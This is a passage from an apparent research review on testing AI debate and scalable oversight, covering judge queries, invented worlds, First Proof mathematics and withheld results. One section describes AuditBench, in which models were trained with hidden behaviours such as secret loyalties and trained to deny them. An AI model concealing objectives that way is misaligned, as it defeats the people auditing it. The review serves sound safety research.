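
The larger judge was almost always right with no queries, although it knew nothing about the continents. Both judges did worse when they could check a few claims.

To find out why, the researcher read debates that a judge had got right without queries and wrong with them. For the larger judge, about 60% of these reversals came from misleading replies by the oracle. The judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle answered "no". In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a fine of 200 units of iron without dispute. The description included the payment but nothing about a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed".

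About 80% of the smaller judge's reversals had a different cause. The judge asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. When the oracle confirmed it, the judge wrongly concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case.

A better oracle might prevent the misleading replies. One of the researcher's collaborators has proposed a follow-up, *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, with a redesigned oracle, stronger models and more cunning dishonest debaters. The collaborator acknowledges that the failures may be artefacts of the first design.

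Real fact-checkers also make mistakes, and theorists have tried to allow for them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a protocol in which Alice argues that a statement is true, and her opponent Bob may change the oracle's answers to a small fraction of possible queries. Alice therefore needs an argument that still holds after those changes. A judge with only one or two queries has little protection of this kind, because one wrong reply is at least half of what it has checked. Even a perfect oracle would not stop a judge from being impressed by true but irrelevant facts, as people also are.

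### How far to trust the numbers

The researcher did not test a judge that saw only the question and the two answers. Even with no queries, the judge read the whole debate, so it is unclear how much of its success came from the arguments rather than from clues in the answers.

The published example contains several such clues. The question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. The right answer has 48 words and includes a date and a percentage, while the wrong answer has 29 words and no figures. The right answer also follows a familiar pattern from real history, in which people who lose their supply of tin learn to smelt iron and end up better off. In the sample debate, the honest side repeated both figures. One example cannot show how common these clues are, but testing a judge that saw only the answers could have measured their effect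 across all 106 questions.

The "strengthened or weakened" question also probably doesn't have one right answer. The debaters mostly agreed on the facts. The dishonest side accepted that iron output had overtaken the old bronze output and that the rival had lost toll revenue, but argued that the new industry was costly and that the rival still controlled the mountain passes. The verdict depends on how much weight each fact deserves and which period is considered, so someone who had read the whole description could reasonably disagree with the answer key. The researcher could have given the description to several independent readers and kept only the questions on which they all agreed with the key.

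The 318 debates also provide less evidence than 318 separate questions would. Three debates on one question share the same facts and answers, so a judge who gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. If *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts on the same question, the effective sample is

318 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

This gives 318 if the verdicts are independent, 159 if *ρ* is 0.5 and 106 if *ρ* is 1. For the larger judge, the rise from 1.9% to 9.4% is about 4.1 standard errors with 318 independent debates and 2.4 with 106, so it is probably real. For the smaller judge, the rise from 18.6% to 26.1% is 2.3 standard errors with 318 and only 1.3 with 106, which could easily be chance. A paired analysis would be more sensitive, because the judges read the same transcripts under each limit, but it would still rest on questions about just three worlds.

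The perfect score with twenty queries is weak evidence that thorough checking helps. A judge who errs 1.9% of the time has almost an even chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates, so twenty queries may be no better than none.

### Planted errors and planted objectives

Experimenters can also plant a fault in real work, for instance by reversing a comparison in a correct program or changing a figure in a report. One debater then defends the work and the other attacks it. Because the experimenters know where the fault is, they can see whether the critic found it or won by complaining about a harmless line. But a planted fault may clash with the style around it, and a model that remembers the original may notice the change. The fault may also differ from the mistakes models make themselves. In the code and puzzle experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the proposer made the errors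 itself. Such errors are more realistic, but the answer key shows only that a solution is wrong, not where.

Researchers can also plant an answer in a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text.

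The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected how easy it was to find. Some models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The best tool had a success rate above 80% on the models trained on documents but helped much less on the others. The investigator may therefore have been detecting traces of the training method, and a model that developed a hidden objective by itself might not have those traces.

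Sheshadri and colleagues used a single investigator, but their models would also suit debate. One AI could accuse a model of a secret loyalty while another defended the model. The test would need some models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise a judge could score perfectly by always believing the accuser.

### Simulated laboratories

In a simulated laboratory, an agent has to gather its own evidence about an unknown law. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 textbook laws, for example by changing an exponent, to produce 108 laws that do not hold in the real world. The agent chooses the settings of an experiment, gets the results from a simulator and tries to work out the law. Altering the law further, or placing it in a larger system with confounding variables, makes the task harder. GPT-5 recovered 92.4% of the easiest laws when they stood alone, but only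 29.9% of the hardest ones in complex systems. Debate experiments need this adjustable difficulty so that a question can be too hard for the judge but not for the debaters. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) also controls how much background knowledge the agent receives.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciGame*, measured how much agents can guess with no evidence. They paired each real law with an altered version and, in one condition, described the system but supplied no data. Without data, GPT-6 Astra wrote accurate formulas for 56.7% of the textbook laws, none of their altered versions, and 23.6% of the laws from papers published after its stated knowledge cutoff. Even a result too new for a model to have memorized may therefore be easy to guess.

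In another condition, the agent saw a formula that combined the real and altered versions and had to decide which one held. Without data, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 98.3% of the textbook laws and none of the altered ones. It averaged 49% over both, about the same as guessing. Pairing each world with a twin keeps a preference for the familiar answer from raising the average score.

A model can also remember a law but be unable to guess what an experimenter has added to it. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulators for 118 research problems, each governed by a new variant of a published formula. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models recovered the published formula but none found the complete variant.

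Some worlds should contain nothing to discover, because if every world in a debate experiment hid an effect, a debater who claimed one without enough evidence would always be on the winning side. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, placed agents in 14 simulated rooms with one altered law each and one room with ordinary physics. A judge model rejected 36.1% of the reports on the ordinary room because they claimed an altered law or explained ordinary events without enough support. One agent decided that a decorative tile reduced friction because a ball travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving when the agent pushed it.

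One of the altered rooms shows what a good debate question might look like. When red and blue balls collided, they changed colour. At first this fitted two explanations, because the balls could be swapping colours or each could be flipping to the other colour. GPT-6 Astra then made two red balls collide. They stayed red, which fitted swapping, whereas flipping would have turned both blue. An honest debater can find this kind of evidence, and a judge with no training in physics can understand it.

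### An illustrative question generator

The benchmarks above test single agents, but a similar program could generate questions for debate. Suppose it simulates 400 plants, half in sunlight and half in shade, and the question is whether an invented tonic makes plants taller. It sets each plant's height in centimetres as follows:

height = 20 + *b* × tonic + 5 × sunlight + random variation

Tonic and sunlight are each 1 if the plant received them and 0 if not. A coin flip sets the hidden effect *b* to 0 or 2. The simulated growers give the tonic to 80% of the plants in sunlight and 20% of those in shade, so treated plants are taller on average by

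*b* + 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = *b* + 3

Even a useless tonic therefore seems to add 3 cm. The debater arguing that the tonic works can cite that difference. The opponent has to point out that treated plants got more sun, and then compare plants in the same light.

| Party | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Experimenter | the formula and the coin flip |
| Debaters | all 400 records and the answer each must defend |
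| Judge | the question, both answers, the debate and a few group averages on request |
| Answers-only judge | the question and both answers |

The amount of random variation helps set the difficulty. With a standard deviation of 4 cm, comparing plants in the same light estimates *b* with a standard error of 0.5 cm. An analyst who says the tonic works whenever the estimate exceeds 1 cm will be wrong about 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 16 cm, the standard error is 2 cm and the same analyst is wrong 31% of the time. The planted answer can then no longer be recovered reliably from the data, so a judge who misses it may have reasoned well. The experimenter should therefore solve each world from the full data first. The experimenter can make the question harder for the judge without weakening the evidence by adding variables or lengthening the chain of causes.

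The answers-only judge should be right half the time. Over 400 independent worlds, its score will usually fall between 45% and 55% by chance, so a score of 60% would reveal a leak. With 106 questions, the range widens to roughly 40% to 60%, so only a large leak would be obvious.

A better method is to generate each world twice, once for each result of the coin flip, with the same questions and candidate answers. Whichever answer the answers-only judge prefers will then be right in one world and wrong in the other. Deleting every question this judge gets right would not solve the problem, because many of those would have been lucky guesses and the judge's first impression would be wrong on all the remaining questions. Generating each world twice would not catch leaks during the debate itself, such as a debater arguing weakly because it has inferred that its side is wrong.

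The answers-only judge is used to test the questions. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a judge working alone receives less information than one who hears a debate, so it is a weak baseline for debate when the debaters hold hidden facts.

Unlike an ordinary answer key, a generator also lets the experimenter check every numerical claim in the debate by calculation, as well as the final answer, and so find the claim that misled the judge.

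### Low cost and tidy evidence

Invented questions are cheap to run. Zhao and colleagues spent $5,843 on 7,920 runs, including scoring, or about 74 cents each. Most of the human effort goes into design. Three experts curated the altered laws for Zheng and colleagues, and Wiemann and colleagues say that people have to design each world added to their collection and write its scoring guide.

The main weakness of invented worlds is that their author decides what counts as evidence. In the tonic example, only sunlight can mislead anyone, the records include it, and the data are good enough to answer the question. Researchers working on an open problem may not know which variables matter, whether anyone has measured them, or whether the existing evidence is enough to settle the question. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are small, with few particles and little noise. Huang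 and colleagues made theirs more realistic by basing the noise on real measurements. Even so, GPT-6's scores on the invented and real versions of the same problems were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.06), though the two versions used different scoring methods.

Debate experiments also give the participants a question, whereas researchers often struggle to find one. When Yang and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra explore freely, it discovered the altered law and supported it with evidence in 16.7% of runs. When they told it to look for a law and gave it a clue, the figure rose to 28.6%.

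Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raise broader concerns about tests with known answers. Experimenters tell a model to argue for the false answer, so the results depend on how well it imitates a genuinely deceptive system. Methods that do well in these tests may also fail in fields where the truth is not available.

For these reasons, a clear failure in an invented world is more informative about debate than a success. If a judge cannot follow an honest argument about 400 plants and one misleading variable, it is unlikely to follow one in a real dispute where nobody has listed the variables.

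## Research questions whose answers experts hold back

Mathematicians often prove a small result months before they publish it. Until then, a few people know the answer, but no model can have read it. Questions about these unpublished results come from real research, so nobody has arranged the evidence in advance, whereas the author of an invented world has to. But such questions are scarce, and usually only an expert can tell whether an answer is right.

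### Ten lemmas and an encrypted answer key

The best-known test of this kind is First Proof, a project run by mathematicians. In February 2026, its eleven founders released ten research questions whose answers they had found but not published. Most were lemmas, small steps in the proofs of larger results (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less.

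The founders posted encrypted copies of their solutions and released the readable versions about a week later. This hid the answers from any model searching the web and prevented the founders from quietly revising a solution after seeing what the models produced.

The answer key was of limited use because a correct proof need not resemble the one in the key. Anyone could enter, and nobody formally graded the results. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reported that OpenAI thought six of its attempts were probably correct, and that mathematicians later found possible holes in at least one of them. Human experts had also worked alongside OpenAI's models. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done alone.

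### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

The organisers ran the next round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Four AI systems each had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. University teams wrote the other three, which were harnesses (programs that call public models many times and combine the results).

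The organisers hid the systems' names and gave each solution to two or three referees from a pool of 30 specialists. Referees either rejected a solution or rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions or needing major revisions. Solutions rated essentially flawless or needing minor revisions passed. An error counted as minor if a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it and the correction would not need review.

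One system returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. Seventeen passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

| System | Solutions that passed | Model costs |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
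| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

The models cost about $9,100 in total, or $234 per solution. ProofCouncil's most expensive attempt cost $951, and the referees rejected it.

Expert time is scarcer than money. The 30 referees met at Harvard for two days, or about six expert-days per problem. This was still quick compared with journal review of a proof, which normally takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The contributors had already spent anywhere from a few hours to four or five months solving a problem. The founders estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year.

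### How a leak comes to light

Holding back a proof does not help if someone has already published it or something close to it. Before choosing the final ten problems, the organisers had the contributors put each candidate to several models under zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store the queries. For the first batch, they had only been able to turn off data sharing, and Google still kept queries for three days and OpenAI for 30 days.

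The organisers dropped two problems after these tests. A model immediately reduced one to a result in the literature. For the other, a model's search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the contributor asked to withdraw the problem. Specialists had proposed both, so an expert's own knowledge of the literature is evidently not enough to rule out that an answer follows from published work.

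A single round of screening can also miss leaks. The organisers could not get ChatGPT 5.5 Pro under zero data retention, so they never screened the problems with one of the strongest systems they were about to test. In the first batch, two leaks were discovered only during the final tests of the chosen questions. Martin Hairer had once posted a short sketch of his proof on his homepage, and a model cited it as if it were a detailed proof. On another question, a model gave Tamara Kolda a more efficient method than her own. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an earlier paper.

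Richard Schwartz's problem in the second batch was a deliberate borderline case. He had already published a proof of a similar theorem about paper Möbius bands, and he changed the setting so that the theorem didn't apply directly. Three systems solved the problem by adapting his published proof, one of them line by line in places. Adapting the proof took some reasoning, but much less than finding the original idea, which had taken Schwartz about four years of intermittent work. In a debate on such a problem, a debater could settle most disputes by quoting the earlier paper, much as debaters in the reading tests quoted the story.

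None of the screening models solved any of the final ten problems, as the organisers wanted for a test of proof-writing. Screening yes-or-no questions this way would bias a debate experiment, as it would with invented worlds.

### Critics without a judge

First Proof did not test debate, but at least one entrant, described in *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), used an internal critic. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro, the author, writes a proof, and another, the critic, looks for gaps and errors. The author then revises the proof, and can also consult a panel of other models or have a separate agent run calculations. The critic retains earlier rounds, but the system replaces it with a fresh one every three rounds. ProofCouncil accepts a proof only if the author marks it as finished and a fresh critic approves it.

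The fresh critic mattered most on Problem 10. The critic that remembered earlier rounds approved seven drafts, but the fresh critic rejected them all, and the referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. A judge who follows a long debate might become too lenient in the same way. Experimenters could check this by giving a second judge only the final statements.

The critics also made mistakes. On Problem 3, they rejected every draft of a solution that the referees passed, and on Problem 8, they approved a proof that depended on a technical claim its references did not support. Schmitt and colleagues later showed GPT-5.5 Pro the faulty proof without the human solution. The model partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. When it also saw the human solution, it asked for major revisions instead. It needed the held-back answer to see how serious the gap was,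 and no such answer exists yet for an open problem.

ProofCouncil's process is not a judged debate, because the author and critic do not defend opposing answers, neither gains when the other loses, and no weaker judge decides between them. The referees graded the finished proofs, so their verdicts don't show whether reading the exchange would have helped them.

The results also do not show how much the critic contributed. On the nine problems ProofCouncil answered, it passed six and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed four. But ProofCouncil had the panel and the calculations as well as the critic, and it cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

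### The third batch

By October 2026, AI systems could solve most problems of this kind. *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark* (First Proof, 2026) reported the results of a third batch, with proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, by then using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its main model, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

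*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that MerLean, an academic harness, solved four problems and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Humanize, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution passed if its average was at least 0.5. Incorrect solutions could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored exactly zero. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. A system whose solution is correct with probability *p* can then expect

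*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

so it should submit only if *p* is above one half. Siege left five problems blank, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and three of its five submissions passed. Most debate experiments make the judge pick a side. A score like this one would also show whether debate helps judges recognize when they should not decide.

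These questions are in one respect more useful for debate than they were in February, when a public model playing the debaters would usually not have known the answer. The October scores show that GPT-6 Astra can now work out most of the answers, so it could play debaters who know more than a non-specialist judge, while the experts still hold a proof that shows which side is right. But three of the five systems in the third batch ran with web search, which in a debate would let debaters look for a leaked answer as well as for evidence.

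### Turning proofs into debates

Few First Proof problems have two opposing answers for debaters to defend. Of the ten problems in the second batch, four state a result and ask for a proof, so only the proof is hidden. Two ask for a description, such as the values for which an inequality holds. The other four are yes-or-no questions, and the answer to three of them is yes. The batch took 60 expert-days to referee but would supply only these four ordinary debate questions.

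The AI-written solutions would supply more questions. One debater could defend a solution and the other could attack it, with the referees' verdict as the hidden answer. The second batch would provide 39 such questions. Since 22 of the solutions failed, a judge who rejected every solution would score 56%. First Proof publishes the solutions and referee reports after each round, so experimenters would have to hold the debates before publication, or use models with an earlier knowledge cutoff and no web access.

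The referee reports also suggest that a non-specialist could judge some kinds of dispute. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially what it had been asked to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. An opponent could expose this by showing the judge the paper. On a probability problem, referees refuted a lemma in the UCLA solution with an explicit counterexample, which a patient judge could check.

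Other flaws would be much harder to demonstrate. In a proof about a random process, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", and the whole argument depended on this technical distinction. The organisers thought a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. On Problem 8, the referees suspected that ProofCouncil's unsupported claim was true, but they agreed that proving it would take substantial work. In a debate about that proof, the critic would have to persuade the judge that it was inadequate even though its conclusion was right and its missing step was probably true.

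Referees also noticed that AI solutions often explained the routine steps in great detail but the hardest step only briefly. This could hide a flaw from a judge, much as an obfuscated argument does, although these referees knew where to look for one.

### When the experts are unsure or mistaken

Specialists sometimes disagreed about whether a solution was good enough. For example, they debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 or ask for major revisions. Scientific American reported the top score in the second batch as "six or seven" because some answers were borderline. The organisers' report lists six passes for ProofCouncil and one missing submission, but their October press release says that its nine correct answers were two more than before, which implies an earlier total of seven. A debate experiment could leave out borderline solutions, but it would then test judges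 only on the clearer cases.

A held-back answer can also be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems whose answers are numbers or short expressions, so a program can grade them. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the research group Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

Errors on that scale can hide a real difference between methods. Suppose a test has two possible answers per question and the key is wrong, at random, on a share *e* of the questions. A judge who is right with probability *a* will have a measured accuracy of

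*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If *e* is one third, a judge who is right 90% of the time scores 63%, and one who is right 70% of the time scores 57%. The 20-point difference in their accuracy shrinks to less than seven points, so an experiment would need at least nine times as many questions to detect it. First Proof guards against such errors by having another specialist check each human solution before the test.

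Grading with models would save the most expert time, but models can be too generous. *QEDBench* (2026) compared model and human grading on university-level proofs, and one model's scores were up to 0.36 higher than the human experts' scores. The best proof-writing model in the study averaged 0.91 from human graders. Giving the grader the published answer helps only partly. *Continual Graph Memory* did so when grading its own attempts at the third batch, and it describes the resulting grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs.

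Making answers easier to check also restricts which questions can be asked. FrontierMath needs answers that a program can recognize. First Proof accepts full proofs, but has limited them to five pages, then eight, then 12. For the first batch, its founders wanted each question to be understandable from a one-page statement, and they acknowledge that many of the questions were too minor to publish on their own. They also emphasize that the test covers only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and worked out the concepts needed to state it. Many disputes between researchers are about those earlier choices. In laboratory science, an unpublished result can at least settle a question that no referee could settle by reading the arguments.

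### Public facts and 507 judges

Using public facts and finding judges who do not know them is much cheaper. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

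The researchers recruited 507 people across five conditions. In each, about half started with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to get more specific questions about them wrong too. The roughly even split let the researchers see whether debate corrected mistaken judges more often than it misled those who started out correct.

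In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant. These figures support debate, but less strongly than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group started below 50%, so judges who just guessed again would also have improved on average. With about a hundred judges per condition, the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy is only a little more than one standard error.

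Confident judges were more often correct. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of verdicts given after a debate were correct, compared with 74.0% among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When judges' votes were combined, with more weight given to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

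The researchers also used models as judges. The table shows their accuracy when they received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

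Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think the facts were probably in the models' training data. If so, the larger models did not need the debate to find the answer. A judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points but can lose 85, so the test mainly measures whether a false argument can make a model abandon a correct answer it already had. On an open question, the judge can't have learned the answer in training.

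The researchers tried to remove this advantage by instructing some model judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement only 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. But being told to believe something false is different from not knowing the answer. The instructions also told judges to change their minds if given good enough reasons, and the researchers suspect that some models treated the two demands as contradictory.

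Another weakness of the answer key is that Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts verified them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, used a better-documented key. Its 121 claims about COVID-19 came from a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles. The human judges had strong and differing beliefs about the pandemic. The researchers also tested model judges on claims about climate change.

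Carro and colleagues report that debate also did better than consultancy in that earlier study, though the human judges there gained less than those in their own study. Using expert-checked claims reduces the risk of a wrong answer key, but it does not hide the answer from a model, because both the claims and the journal articles are public. Studies like these are therefore more informative about human judges than about model judges. Even with human judges, the debaters can draw on a published consensus, which does not exist for an open question.

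### Predicting what an expert will conclude

If expert time is the main limit, experimenters could have an expert answer only a random sample of the questions. One team tried this with ten claims that a researcher picked from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of European industrialization. Forecasters predicted what she would conclude about each claim after roughly 45 minutes of research, and their pay depended partly on how much they improved on the group's average prediction. She then investigated eight of the claims, chosen at random. The forecasters did not know which eight these would be, so they had a reason to work on all ten.

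The averaged predictions of 19 forecasters recruited through a mailing list were fairly accurate, scoring about as well as someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Paid crowdworkers and the researcher's own three-minute guesses scored more like someone who had given it 5%. The comparison between the forecasters and the crowdworkers is not entirely fair, because the crowdworkers had less information about who would judge the claims.

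The team estimated that a group prediction in this trial cost 20% more than asking the researcher directly. But forecasting could save expert time. With 100 claims, the researcher would investigate only a random ten, which would take seven and a half hours instead of 75.

The same approach would work for debate. Two models could argue about 100 research questions before a judge, and an expert would then investigate ten of them. Debaters who cannot tell which questions the expert will check have a reason to argue well on all of them. But with only ten checked questions, the estimate of the judge's accuracy would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points if the judge is right half the time. Reducing that to five points would take 100 checked questions, so sampling does not reduce the expert work needed for a precise evaluation.

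This method also uses an expert's opinion in place of the truth. A forecaster who knows that the researcher tends to be sceptical can predict her answer without learning anything about history, and a debater could likewise cater to her views. Before giving her answers, the researcher read the sources the forecasters had found, but not their predictions. This may have made her work faster, but it gave the forecasters some influence over the answers they were trying to predict. In a debate experiment, the expert should not see the transcripts until her answers are final.

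### Conjectures waiting for a proof

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. If a judge rules on a debate about one today and somebody settles it next year, the result shows whether the judge was right. That result is unusually reliable if a proof checker such as Lean has verified every logical step by computer. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on an evolving benchmark for verified discovery, cites a Lean version of a solution to the Hopf problem, a famous question about the six-dimensional sphere. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but they no longer have to check the proof themselves.

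The wait for an answer may be long. Two contributors to First Proof's second batch said a conjecture related to their problem was almost 40 years old and still only partly resolved. But AI systems have begun to solve some open problems. Schmitt and colleagues ran ProofCouncil on 30 problems submitted by other researchers, at about $213 per attempt. Those researchers reviewed 21 of the results and judged five to be complete solutions.

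As with other questions whose answers come later, such a debate can fairly test whether argument improves a judge's forecast, but not whether debate exposes a lie. Before a proof exists, debaters can offer numerical evidence, analogies with solved problems and reports of failed attempts, and the side that turns out to be wrong may have had the better evidence at the time. If one debater finds a proof, a proof checker can verify it, so the judge has nothing left to decide.

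Always guessing the more common answer can also be hard to beat. Suppose four in five of the conjectures on a list turn out to be true. A judge who always guessed "true" would be right 80% of the time. With 30 resolved conjectures, the standard error on that accuracy is seven percentage points, so debate would have to raise accuracy to about 95% to be clearly better.

Information about an answer can leak even when a problem is listed as open. Erdős Problem 539 asks how fast a certain quantity grows with *n*, and the published bounds put it between *n*^(1/2) and *n*^(2/3). ProofCouncil proved that the exponent is 1/2, and another AI system formalized that conclusion in Lean. But Imre Leader had already announced in a 2009 seminar abstract that 2/3 was not the right exponent, a result of joint work with Béla Bollobás. Schmitt and colleagues found no written account of that work. A debater who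 had seen the abstract could have argued confidently against 2/3 while the standard database still listed the problem as open. Similarly, an AI developer might have an unpublished proof of a conjecture that outside experimenters are debating with its models.

The problems that get resolved are a biased sample, because they are the ones that current AI systems and mathematicians can settle. A debate method that does well on them may do worse on those that stay open. Experimenters should therefore finalize the list of conjectures and record the judge's probabilities before any proof appears, then report how many conjectures were still open when they stopped waiting for proofs.

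## Experimental results that have not been published

A laboratory that has finished an experiment but not published it has an answer that outsiders cannot look up. It can disclose the method, withhold the result, and let people or models argue about what it found. Nobody has to referee the arguments, as mathematicians had to referee the First Proof solutions, because the measurement shows which side was right. A judged debate of this kind would have four steps:

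1. The laboratory describes the experiment, states what would count as each outcome, and locks the result away.
2. Two debaters each argue for one outcome.
3. A judge gives a probability before the debate and another after it.
4. The laboratory releases the result, and the researchers score both probabilities.

Because the debaters do not know the result, this design tests whether their arguments improve the judge's forecast, not whether an honest debater can beat a dishonest one.

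### Blind prediction in biology

Structural biologists have organised contests around withheld results since 1994. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years, laboratories that have worked out a protein's three-dimensional shape, or are about to, give the organisers its amino-acid sequence but withhold the shape. Teams submit predicted shapes by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structure, without knowing which team made which prediction. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100. It could not have achieved this score by memorising the answers, because the structures were not yet public when the teams made their predictions.

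CASP gets its answers with little extra work, because the laboratories would have done the experiments anyway. Proteins also suit the format unusually well because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so a good enough predictor can work out the answer from what the organisers disclose. In many other experiments, the result depends on details that the description leaves out or that nobody understands yet.

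### Predicting which research idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could predict, from descriptions of two AI research methods, which would win on more of a set of benchmarks. Most of the questions came from conference papers. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods and gave it a tool for finding and summarizing related papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 published pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the training. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4%, while majority votes among five researchers scored 48.9%.

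A separate set of questions used unreleased results from an earlier study, which had collected 35 new ideas for prompting language models, about half from an AI agent and half from human researchers, and paid experts to implement them. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to beat and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. Their system correctly predicted which method did better in 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%).

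Implementing each idea took an average of 103.4 expert hours, so the whole set took

35 × 103.4 = 3,619 hours

or about 110 hours for each usable pair. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 47% to 78%. It includes 50%, the score expected from guessing, and the 77% that the system scored on published pairs. The test therefore cannot establish that the system predicts new results at all, or that leakage inflated its score on the published ones. It does make near-perfect accuracy very unlikely. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 356 pairs, or 39,000 hours at the same rate.

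As with the lists of conjectures, a simple rule may be hard to beat, because every pair compares a new idea with an established method. If 21 of the 33 new ideas had failed, for example, a judge who always chose the established method would have tied with the system.

The larger test also suggests that a model may be able to predict a result but not argue for it. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on outcomes alone, it scored 77.0%. When they trained it to write out its reasoning first, using explanations it had generated itself, it scored 48.0%. They suspect that the explanations were poor because the untrained model was close to guessing.

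Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a smaller loss of accuracy from explaining answers with better training in reasoning. Their eight-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% when it gave only an answer and 71.35% when it explained itself. They used public leaderboards, so this was not a test on withheld results. But a debater has to give reasons, so a debate may convey less than the debater could predict.

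### Results too recent for the model to have seen

Most researchers avoid the cost of new experiments by using results published after a model's knowledge cutoff. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts turned recent papers in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 questions. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%.

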